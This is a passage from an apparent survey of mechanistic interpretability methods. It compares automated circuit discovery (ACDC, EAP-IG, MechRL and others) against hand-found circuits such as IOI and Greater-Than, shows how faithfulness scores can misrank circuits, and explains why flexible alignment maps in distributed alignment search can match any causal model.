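JuntaLearner clearly beats the gradient estimates but scores about the same as exact patching of single heads, which ignores interactions. Redundancy may therefore harm the ranking of heads in these tasks less than the example of A and B suggests. JuntaLearner scored higher, at 0.61, 0.67 and 0.54, when Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose the best setting for each task and measure, but choosing settings by their results inflates the scores.

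The comparison between settings is better evidence that sets matter. A statistical model fitted to the training runs predicted that shrinking sets would beat single heads on all three measures in every language model. The benefit of witnesses is less clear. Using all the available witnesses lowered every measure on Llama and GPT-2 small, even though the example of the name-copying heads comes from GPT-2 small. On Qwen3, it made circuits more specific to their task but worse on the other two measures.

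JuntaLearner also saves time on large models, because the compute it needs doesn't grow with the number of heads. On Llama's slowest task, it took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than exact patching. The researcher still has to supply the prompt pairs, the score and the unit, and the main experiments cover only attention heads.

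### When one circuit hides several mechanisms

All these methods assume that the model uses one mechanism for the whole dataset. Rai and colleagues tested that assumption on examples that clearly need different mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with entity-binding prompts, which list objects in boxes and ask what one box contains. They used EAP-IG to find circuits containing 5% of Llama-3.1-8B's connections.

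| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The separate circuits fail on each other's task, so they can't be the same mechanism. The mixed circuit does at least as well as both, so its scores don't show that anything is wrong. Of its connections, 28% belong to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the entity-binding circuit, so it is mostly a combination of the two. The model has around a million connections, so a circuit with 5% of them is easily large enough to contain more than one mechanism.

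Researchers would not mix these tasks by accident, but prompts for a single task can differ in similar ways. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to IOI prompts or by asking about a different box. For each pair, they found one circuit per variant and tested it on the other variant's prompts. They counted a failure only if faithfulness fell by more than they would expect by chance.

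| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret. In one case, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for two numbers failed on three. The longer problem may need everything the shorter one needs, plus something more. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. In sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated pattern, every circuit transferred.

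To separate mechanisms, Rai and colleagues group the examples before looking for circuits. They calculate the EAP-IG estimates for each example and mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total. They compress each pattern of marks into 20 numbers, then use a standard clustering algorithm to group examples with similar patterns. Any circuit discovery method can then run on each group.

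When they clustered examples from different tasks, every group contained examples from only one task. Within a task, they focused on the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred. All the IOI examples and 87–99% of the entity-binding examples landed in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The resulting circuits clearly divided the variants between them in four of the seven pairs and weakly in a fifth, but random groups also showed a division in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

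So the remedy works best where the mechanisms differ most. Within tasks, Rai and colleagues also had to use the known number of variants to set the number of groups, because choosing it automatically produced too many. A researcher with a new dataset wouldn't know that number, and would still have to work out what the examples in each group have in common.

### Reusing a search across behaviours

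Circuit discovery normally starts from scratch for each new behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to do the pruning, so that what it learned on some behaviours could help with others. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts towards those that earn more reward.

The program starts with 3,000 candidate connections in GPT-2 small. At each step it can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 of them, remove all the remaining connections out of one component, or stop. Its reward for a step is the change in

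Φ = w · (1 − k/K) − λ · max(0, f_target − f)

where k is the number of connections left, K = 3,000, f is the current faithfulness, and w and λ are weights. The first term rewards smaller circuits. The second is a heavy penalty that applies only if faithfulness falls below a target.

Khadka trained the program on 12 behaviours: four variants each of IOI, the Python task and a task where the model completes a range of years. He then applied it unchanged to seven others. It reached a faithfulness of 0.997 when the model had to choose "he" or "she" after a name, but only 0.826 on a simple logic problem. A short period of extra training on each new behaviour improved the circuits. Programs trained from scratch kept 1.3 to 3.3 times as many connections, even after more than twice as much training. This is good evidence that some of what the program had learned about pruning carried over.

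The table gives circuit sizes for five of the ten behaviours in Khadka's comparison. For ACDC and EAP-IG, it shows the smallest circuit found with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. The MechRL circuits for the last three behaviours were found with the extra training.

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Range of years | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 100 | 390 |
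| Simple logic problem | 108 | None within 3,000 | 290 |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 2,000 | 700 |

ACDC's circuits were smaller than MechRL's on nine of the ten behaviours. On the tenth, which asks for the capital of a country, ACDC never reached 0.9. It also needed more runs of GPT-2 small, averaging about 8,300 per behaviour compared with about 2,500 for MechRL. But training MechRL took about 600,000 runs, so it would have to handle roughly 100 new behaviours before it used fewer runs in total than ACDC, and its circuits would usually be larger. The extra training adds about 40,000 runs per behaviour, which is more than ACDC needs for its search. Khadka doesn't claim that MechRL saves runs overall and presents the result as evidence that a program can learn to search for circuits.

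Before MechRL can search for a circuit, someone must still write pairs of prompts for the behaviour (Khadka used 20), choose a score and a unit, and set the faithfulness target. EAP-IG then ranks the connections and discards about 90% of them, so the program can never recover a connection ranked below the top 3,000. The program does correct some ranking errors among the connections that remain. An equally large circuit based on EAP-IG's ranking alone would have missed 30% to 50% of the connections the program kept, and deleting those connections lowered faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours. Khadka had to leave out induction, in which the model continues a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, because a faithful circuit for it required around 16,000 candidates.

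## How automatically found circuits compare with circuits found by hand

The algorithms in the previous section return components or connections, and someone has to judge whether they are the right ones. Researchers first tested whether an algorithm could find circuits that people had already worked out by hand. The most detailed of these was the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

### Tracing the IOI circuit by hand

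Wang and colleagues began with a simple algorithm for the task that finds all the names in the sentence, discards any that appear twice, and outputs the one that remains. They then worked backwards from the model's output. At each step they looked for heads that directly affect the part they had already explained, guessed what those heads do, and designed an experiment to test the guess.

They found the heads with path patching, which replaces a head's output only on its direct routes to a chosen target, not on routes through other heads. The replacement outputs came from prompts with the same sentence structure but three unrelated names. When the target was the final logits, patching any of three late heads greatly reduced the model's preference for the right name, while patching either of two other heads increased it.

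The three heads put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name, so Wang and colleagues guessed that they copy whichever name they attend to. To check, they took the vector for a name from an early layer and applied the head's weights to it, as if the head attended only to that name. For each of the three heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens in over 95% of samples, compared with under 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called the three heads name movers. The two heads with the opposite effect passed the same test with the sign reversed, so they lower the score of whichever name they attend to.

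To find what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", Wang and colleagues used path patching with the name movers' queries as the target. They found four earlier heads, which attend from the last word of the prompt to the second "John". When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John". These heads might pass on which name is repeated or where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues tested prompts that changed one of these facts and kept the other, and found that both matter but that the position matters more.

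The position comes from still earlier heads, which detect the repetition. Some attend from the second "John" to the first, and others attend to the word just after the first. Patching these heads from prompts with a different position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the four heads they feed into, compared with less than 8% when the prompts had a different repeated name in the same position. So these heads mainly pass on a pointer to a place in the sentence.

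A list of connections could include the edge from one of these heads to a name mover, but it wouldn't show that the edge carries a position. Knowing the roles also led to the prediction that if the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When they inserted another mention of "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit.

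Wang and colleagues' own tests show that the circuit is incomplete, although it keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference, a good score for faithfulness. If the circuit contained everything that matters, removing the same heads from it and from the full model would affect both equally. This roughly held when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But when they searched for the worst sets to remove, they found some that left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, almost as much as the original logit difference of 3.56. Their experiments also left every MLP in place, although the model fails at the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

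A smaller circuit without the backup name movers or the heads that lower the right name's score had a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was 0.46 away. Anyone who chose by faithfulness alone would pick the smaller circuit, even though it leaves out heads that affect the answer.

### The Greater-Than circuit

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible completion. They scored the model by the probability it gives to valid years minus the probability it gives to invalid ones. Their source prompts have start years ending in 01, which rule out almost no completions.

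The circuit has two fairly distinct parts. Earlier components, including attention heads, detect the start year, and the last few MLPs raise the probability of later years. The same circuit is also active on related tasks.

### What ACDC recovered

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on both circuits in 2023. On IOI, using 50 prompts from a single template, ACDC took eight minutes to find a circuit with nine heads, all of which were among the 26 in the circuit found by hand. The nine included name movers and the heads that steer their attention. The paper is inconsistent about whether they also included the heads that copy information from the previous token. ACDC found the heads that reduce the correct name's score only at a much lower threshold. The circuit it returned at that threshold had 443 connections and also included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified.

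On the Greater-Than task, ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 connections. All 68 were in the hand-made circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. But the hand-made circuit has 262 connections in Conmy and colleagues' version, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them.

A good result at one threshold also doesn't show that the method works at others, so Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at many thresholds. At each one, they compared the share of the hand-made circuit's connections that ACDC kept with the share of other connections it kept by mistake. The area under the resulting curve is 1 if some threshold separates the two kinds of connection perfectly, and about 0.5 for guessing. They joined the points on the curve pessimistically, which can lower the area.

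The table gives the areas for the two circuits and for the circuit found by hand in the small transformer that completes Python documentation. The task score is the logit difference for IOI and Python and the probability difference for Greater-Than.

| Circuit | KL divergence, source activations | KL divergence, zeros | Task score, source activations | Task score, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
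| Greater-Than | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

On IOI and Greater-Than, ACDC did well with KL divergence and source activations, but it did little better than guessing with the task score. The run that found the 68 correct connections used the task score, the setting with an area of 0.46. So ACDC could do very well at one threshold in a setting where it did badly overall, and a researcher without the hand-made circuit would have no obvious way to pick that threshold.

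Whether ACDC outperforms other methods depends on the same choices. With KL divergence and source activations, ACDC beat a version of subnetwork probing on all three circuits. But with the task score on Greater-Than, subnetwork probing reached 0.81 and ACDC only 0.46.

### When the answer key may be wrong

These tests treat a circuit found by hand as correct. An algorithm's score therefore drops if it finds a real connection that the researchers missed or leaves out one that they included by mistake. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits they used for comparison probably contain both kinds of error.

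The Python circuit had errors of both kinds. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak, who found it by hand, listed eight heads. Two of these did not matter on the test prompts, so Conmy and colleagues left them out of the answer key. ACDC also found a head that was not on their list but that Heimersheim and Janiak had later added to improve performance.

Turning a published explanation into an answer key also takes guesswork. Wang and colleagues described which classes of heads feed into which others. Conmy and colleagues turned this into 1,041 connections by linking every head in one class to every head in the next, without testing each link. For Greater-Than, they left out many early connections from the original circuit because these would have made up over half of the answer key. Another team, discussed later in this section, represented the same three circuits with 963, 235 and 24 connections,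 compared with Conmy and colleagues' 1,041, 262 and 37.

The comparison is also circular in a deeper way, because ACDC and the researchers both relied on patching, often with similar source prompts. If patching tends to miss some kind of component, both circuits will omit it, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A match is therefore good evidence that ACDC can save researchers work, but weaker evidence that either circuit is right.

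### Networks with built-in mechanisms

One way to know the correct circuit is to build it into the network. Tracr does this by compiling short programs into transformers, but most of the resulting weights and activations are zero, unlike in trained networks. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained ordinary transformers to use mechanisms they had chosen. Their benchmark has 86 such networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit.

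The training method reverses DAS. Gupta and colleagues choose a place in the network for each variable of a causal model, then train the network until patching those places has the effect the causal model predicts.

This isn't enough by itself, because the rest of the network may still influence the output. Suppose the network should compute 3x + 2 in a component called A. It may also have components B and C, which output x and −x. The network then adds all three outputs together. The table shows what happens with a base input of 1 and a source input of 4.

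| Component patched | A | B | C | Output | Output if only A matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 14 | 1 | −1 | 14 | 14 |
| B | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 | 5 |

Training that patches only A would never detect B and C, because they cancel out. Gupta and colleagues therefore also patch components outside the intended mechanism and penalise any change in the output. They trained their 16 main networks until patching inside and outside the mechanism had the intended result on every validation example.

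In their comparison of five discovery methods on these 16 networks, ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing over whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). Tests against hand-made circuits had not settled which of these two methods was better. EAP-IG's performance was close to ACDC's, and plain EAP did poorly.

However, these networks are small, and each performs only one task. The IOI network has six layers of four heads, and its 64-number vectors are large enough that concepts rarely need to share neurons. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks resemble normally trained ones more closely than Tracr's do in how discovery methods behave on them. That makes the benchmark a better test than Tracr, but a method could still pass it and fail on a language model that does thousands of things at once.

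### Scoring circuits without an answer key

The true circuits in ordinary language models are unknown, so the circuit track of the MIB benchmark scores circuits mainly by faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues tested four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, on IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Each prompt has a fixed source prompt, so all methods use the same patches. The benchmark evaluates submissions on a hidden test set, which for IOI contains names and objects absent from the public data. It also includes one InterpBench-style network with a built-in IOI mechanism.

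The table shows some of the 2025 results. The first column of numbers gives the area under the curve for recovering the built-in circuit, where higher is better. The other columns give the circuit-model distance (CMD), where 0 is best.

| Method | Built-in circuit | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
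| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| EAP, source activations | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |

EAP-IG had the best average score across the benchmark. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on two of the three networks where Mueller and colleagues could run it, even though EAP and EAP-IG only approximate what it measures. The researchers suggest that exact patching ran so slowly that they had to use too few examples, and that effects measured one connection at a time don't predict what happens when many connections are cut together.

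The method that does best on one kind of score doesn't always do best on the other. Exact patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 small but did worse than a random ranking at finding the built-in circuit. EAP was slightly better at finding the built-in circuit with average activations than with source activations, but average activations made its CMD on GPT-2 small about ten times worse. Mueller and colleagues expected source activations to do well on CMD, because the test also patches with them. So a method can get a better CMD partly because it uses the same replacement as the test. But the results on the built-in circuit come from only one small network, which may not be typical.

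Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) took a stricter approach in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They developed statistical tests for three criteria that an ideal circuit should meet: it preserves the model's behaviour, the behaviour is localised in it, and it contains nothing unnecessary. They tested six circuits from earlier research. The synthetic circuits, which people had hard-coded into the model, met the criteria, while those that researchers had discovered in trained transformers met them only to varying degrees. This could mean that the discovered circuits contain mistakes, or that trained networks don't divide neatly into circuits.

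Even a simple faithfulness score depends on how the experimenter runs the test. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven studies and found that no two were the same. Four of them produced or tested the circuits in this section:

| Study | Parts replaced | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Heads outside the circuit, at particular tokens | Average over prompts with three names |
| Greater-Than | Paths outside the circuit | Activations from a source prompt |
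| Python documentation | Heads inside the circuit, during a run on the source prompt | Activations from the base prompt |
| ACDC | Connections outside the circuit | Activations from a source prompt |

These differences change what the circuit has to do to pass the test. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing whole heads, which left every connection between two heads in the circuit intact, including connections that are not part of the circuit. Replacing single connections is a harder test. The test in the Python study restores the heads in the circuit and lets the rest of the network respond to them, so information can reach the output through connections outside the circuit.

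The faithfulness score also depends on the replacement value. Zeros remove information that is constant across the prompts, such as the fact that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to supply that information too. Source activations and averages leave it in place. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, and that small changes in method can alter it greatly. Seth and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues' finding that changing the replacement can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, and they designed their software to report six checks instead of one score.

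### When the score favours the worse circuit

A score that changes with the method might still rank circuits correctly. In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They took pairs of circuits with the same number of connections and checked whether the more faithful one was also better at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts.

The comparison covered ten networks from InterpBench and four tasks with circuits found by hand: IOI, Greater-Than, the Python task, and one where GPT-2 small predicts the letters of an acronym. EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a learned mask over connections each ran 30 times on each task, with the circuit size fixed at that of the known circuit so that the results could be compared on equal terms. The table shows how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model, averaged over the different circuits each method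 found. For Greater-Than, it shows how often the answer was a valid year.

| Task | Hand-made circuit | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 99.0% | 90.5% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Greater-Than | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Python documentation | 34.0% | 27.9% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| Acronyms | 87.7% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 33.1% |

The hand-made circuits are hard to beat on IOI and acronyms. On Greater-Than, the best automatic methods match the hand-made circuit. No circuit does well on the Python task at this size, and even the hand-made one reproduces only about a third of the model's answers.

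Geng and colleagues then compared every pair of circuits found by the same method for the same task. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts and measured agreement with the model's answers on 100 others. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better KL divergence has the worse agreement. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four tasks with hand-made circuits. The figure in brackets is the average loss in agreement, in percentage points, from choosing the more faithful circuit in those pairs.

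| Method | Source activations | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Learned mask | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Even with source activations, the worse circuit scored better on faithfulness in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Other scores were no more reliable. Across all four methods combined, the rate was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for the probability difference.

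Most of these errors are small, though. Geng and colleagues tested each circuit on 100 prompts with three source prompts each, so on IOI an average loss of one or two points corresponds to about three to six answers out of 300. Another set of prompts might well reverse some of these pairs.

KL divergence and agreement can also rank circuits differently even when neither metric is faulty. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.52 and "John" 0.48. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a KL divergence of only 0.002 but picks the wrong answer, while one that gives them 0.80 and 0.20 picks the right answer but has a KL divergence of 0.20. Geng and colleagues recognise this possibility, and argue that what matters is whether such disagreements lead people to choose noticeably worse circuits.

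Their controlled experiment gives clearer cases. They started from each known circuit and swapped some of its parts for parts from outside it, from a single swap up to 75% of the circuit. No discovery algorithm was involved, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation. These are the results for pairs of edited circuits, with the average loss again in brackets:

| Task | Source activations | Average activations | Zeros |
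|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On Greater-Than, using zeros instead of source activations as replacements raised the misranking rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, so choosing by faithfulness was no better than chance. Greater-Than circuits with half their connections swapped gave a valid year only 56% of the time on average, compared with 99.7% for the hand-made circuit. Despite this large gap, faithfulness measured with zeros misranked the swapped and hand-made circuits in 26 of 30 comparisons.

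However, zeros can work better than average activations. When Geng and colleagues compared the hand-made IOI circuit with its edited versions, faithfulness misranked 33.9% of the pairs with average activations and only 3.9% with zeros.

Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the network. When the experimenter replaces those signals, the components receive abnormal inputs, and a circuit may score well because the replacements disrupt it less than the circuit it is compared with.

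To test this explanation, they chose 100 pairs from the automatic searches in which agreement differed by at least half a point and which faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts. For some connections outside the circuits, they restored the full model's signals on the same prompt, leaving the other replacements in place. They tried up to 50 random selections of connections per pair, and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

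This corrected 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 originally tested with source activations. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the outside signals, typically the inputs to a single component. The replaced signals can therefore determine which circuit looks more faithful. But context distortion doesn't necessarily cause 96% of all misrankings, because the pairs were not a random sample, and with 50 attempts per pair the same search might also turn some correct rankings into wrong ones. The restored signals may also contain information that the circuit could not compute on its own.

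The standard for judging which circuit is better has a similar weakness. A circuit can't run on its own, so Geng and colleagues measured agreement while replacing everything outside it with source activations. Faithfulness can also be measured by replacing activations with zeros, and when the two interventions give conflicting results, the experiment assumes that the one with source activations is right. The hand-made IOI and Greater-Than circuits give this assumption some support, since they do very well on the source-activation measure and get worse as more of their connections are swapped.

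A circuit that agrees with the network's answers isn't necessarily the mechanism that produces them, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. On one InterpBench task, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the network 100% of the time, while the mechanism that Gupta and colleagues had built into the network agreed 97.8% of the time.

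## What a successful match proves

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in distributed alignment search (DAS) may reflect the freedom of the search as much as the network itself. IIA measures how often swapping activations changes the output as the causal model predicts, and a high score is usually taken to show that the network implements that model. This seems to be stronger evidence than a circuit reproducing the network's answers, because IIA measures the effect of an intervention. But DAS chooses where to swap, and it is trained to make the outputs match the causal model's predictions.

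### Searching a network that has learned nothing

Geiger and colleagues checked for this by running DAS on untrained networks with random weights. These networks perform at chance (50%) on the equality task, so they have no mechanism for it. The input always had 16 numbers, while the width of the hidden layer varied. DAS couldn't raise the IIA at all in small networks, but the IIA increased when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input.

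Geiger and colleagues had predicted this, because a wider layer contains more random structure for the search to use. They also conclude that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviours from random structure. The results from the small networks support that conclusion, but those from the wide networks suggest that DAS can at least partly construct them.

The trained equality networks had only 16 or 32 neurons per layer, so this problem probably doesn't explain their perfect scores. Width matters because a rotation of n coordinates has n(n − 1)/2 free parameters:

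| Network | Coordinates rotated | Free parameters | Training examples for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality network | 16 | 120 | 640,000 |
| BERT | 768 | 294,528 | 10,000 or 24,000 |
| Alpaca | 4,096 | 8,386,560 | 20,000 |

Some of these parameters don't matter, because rotating the axes within the swapped subspace has no effect, but the searches in BERT and Alpaca still had far more freedom. Wu and colleagues' baseline applied random rotations to the trained network without a search, so it doesn't measure how well a learned rotation could do on an untrained network.

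### Why an unrestricted map can match anything

A rotation is only one kind of alignment map. Causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, allows any reversible function from activations to new coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is too permissive. Under a few assumptions, whenever a network and a causal model both solve a task, some such map matches them perfectly.

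Their proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. In an addition example, we give every problem its own code, and the map turns the network's activations into two coordinates that each contain the whole code. If the base input is 13 + 8 and the source is 24 + 5, the base becomes (1308, 1308) and the source becomes (2405, 2405).

Now we assign the first coordinate to the variable we want to test. Swapping it gives (2405, 1308), a combination that no ordinary problem produces. The map must turn this pair back into activations, but nothing so far determines which ones. We can therefore choose activations that make the later layers output whatever the causal model predicts:

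| Variable in the causal model | Predicted answer after the swap | Where the map sends (2405, 1308) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to carry a one | 11 | Activations that lead to 11 |
| Sum of the ones column | 19 | Activations that lead to 19 |
| First number | 32 | Activations that lead to 32 |

The network is the same in all three rows. The two codes identify both problems, which is enough information to work out any causal model's answer, and the map computes that answer. If we do the same for every pair of problems, the IIA is 100% for whichever causal model we choose.

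The full proof needs five assumptions:

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on | Every input needs its own code, with unused values left over |
| No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer | The map must be able to tell which input it received |
| In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer | The map needs somewhere to send each swapped combination |
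| The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the causal model's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare per layer | Each variable needs a coordinate, and the base input's code must survive the swap |
| The network gives the right answer to every input | The network and the causal model must also agree when there is no swap |

Most of these assumptions are plausible for language models. Text and digital images satisfy the first. Sutter and colleagues support the second by proving that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all inputs distinct, if we ignore numerical rounding. The third can fail because some language models may be unable to output certain tokens, but earlier research found this is rare in practice.

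The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. Gradient descent may not be able to find it from a limited number of examples, and Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

### What flexible maps do in practice

To see whether training can produce such maps, Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiment with three kinds of map. The simplest swapped single neurons, and the second was linear, like the map in DAS. The most flexible was a reversible neural network, which can bend the activation space as well as rotate it. They scored all the maps on swaps held out from training.

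The match for the two equalities was much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones with linear maps, but nearly perfect in every layer with the neural network as the map. A researcher who used only the flexible map would have missed the difference between layers that DAS had found.

Sutter and colleagues also tried the flexible maps on networks with random weights. In the first layer, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% for the two equalities, although the network couldn't do the task. As they trained the network, the IIA of simpler maps gradually rose to a similar level.

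Even the flexible map failed to match the causal model that stores the identity of the first object, where IIA stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map. The network still had this information, as Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activations among 1.28 million. The map seems to have been too small, because it could fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy but stayed below 55% on 1.28 million. So a low score with a flexible map doesn't prove that a variable is missing, and a map of limited size can still favour some causal models over others.

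Sutter and colleagues then tested the IOI task on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Their causal model has one variable, the order of the names. In "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the order is ABBA, so the answer is the first name, "Juana". If the second sentence began with "Juana", the order would be ABAB and the answer would be "Kristi". Setting the variable to the other order should therefore switch the answer. The score is based only on the two names, so guessing gives about 50%.

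When the map was a neural network, IIA reached 100% on randomly initialised models of all four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models can't do the task even after training. The maps also worked on the trained versions of these models, though less well.

The largest model starts to learn the task around training step 3,000. How early a map succeeded depended on its complexity:

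| Alignment map | Result on the 410-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Neural network with 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout training, including with random weights |
| Neural network with 4 layers | Mostly similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Neural network with 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

Training therefore changed how complex a map had to be to score well, even though the most complex map scored almost the same at every stage. This change is better evidence about what the model learned than any single IIA score.

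The theorem assumes that the model solves the task, so it doesn't cover the random models. But the proof uses that assumption only to make the answers right without a swap, while these experiments score answers after a swap. A random network may choose the wrong name without a swap and still have activations that lead to either name. The map can then send each swapped combination to activations that lead to the right name.

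In the main IOI experiment, the test sentences were new, but the names in them could also occur in the training data. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model using test names that were not in the training data. They found no map that worked on the random model, but on the trained model the neural network map still scored 100% and the linear map scored reasonably well. Memorised names therefore probably explain much of the random model's perfect match in the main experiment, but not the trained model's match.

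However, testing on new inputs doesn't always reveal a false match. The equality task represents objects by random vectors, so the test swaps contained objects that were not in the map's training data, yet the IIA on random networks still exceeded 80%. The map itself may have learned to compare objects, which would also work on new ones.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Linear maps can't build the lookup table because, once the subspace is fixed, every swap moves the base activations by the difference between source and base within that subspace. The destination can't be set separately for each pair of inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to DAS, although the results on wide random networks show that a linear search can still find false matches.

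DAS relies on an extra assumption, since it can find a variable only if the network stores it in a linear subspace. If researchers drop this assumption, they can search for variables stored in other ways, but a perfect match may then mean nothing. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because there is no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. Some methods lie between the two options. HyperDAS, for example, makes linear swaps but adapts them to each pair of prompts, which gives it more freedom than one fixed rotation.

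Networks with a known algorithm provide some support for linear maps. Sutter and colleagues used the task "(p and q) or (q and r)", where each letter stands for whether two objects match. One algorithm computes "p and q" and "q and r", then checks whether either is true. Another computes "p or r", then checks whether both that and q are true. They trained one network to use each algorithm and tested both causal models on it. These are the results in the second layer:

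| Algorithm the network learned | Linear map: correct causal model | Linear map: other causal model | Neural network map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "p and q", "q and r" | Perfect | About 0.75 | Almost no difference between the causal models |
| q, "p or r" | Perfect | About 0.65 | Perfect for both causal models |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while the flexible map did not distinguish the algorithms. But the training method had placed each variable in its own group of neurons in the second layer, which is an especially simple kind of linear representation. The experiment shows that linear maps work when variables are represented linearly, but not that ordinarily trained networks represent them that way.

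In the Pythia experiment, the linear map's IIA rose along with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say that this intuitively favours the linear assumption, but that they can't formally justify the intuition. The linear map's IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the map itself may have learned part of the task.

Other research, reviewed by Sutter and colleagues, has found representations that don't look linear, such as days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix in language models. DAS can still work with such shapes. A circle, for example, lies in a plane, and DAS can swap the whole plane. A problem arises if two variables share the plane, for example if one determines the angle around the circle and the other its radius. Swapping the plane would then change both, and no smaller linear subspace would isolate either.

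Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that a non-linear map may be more suitable when a variable lies on a curved surface, but note that such maps are hard to compute. Using DAS to test whether representations are linear would be circular, because DAS assumes that they are.

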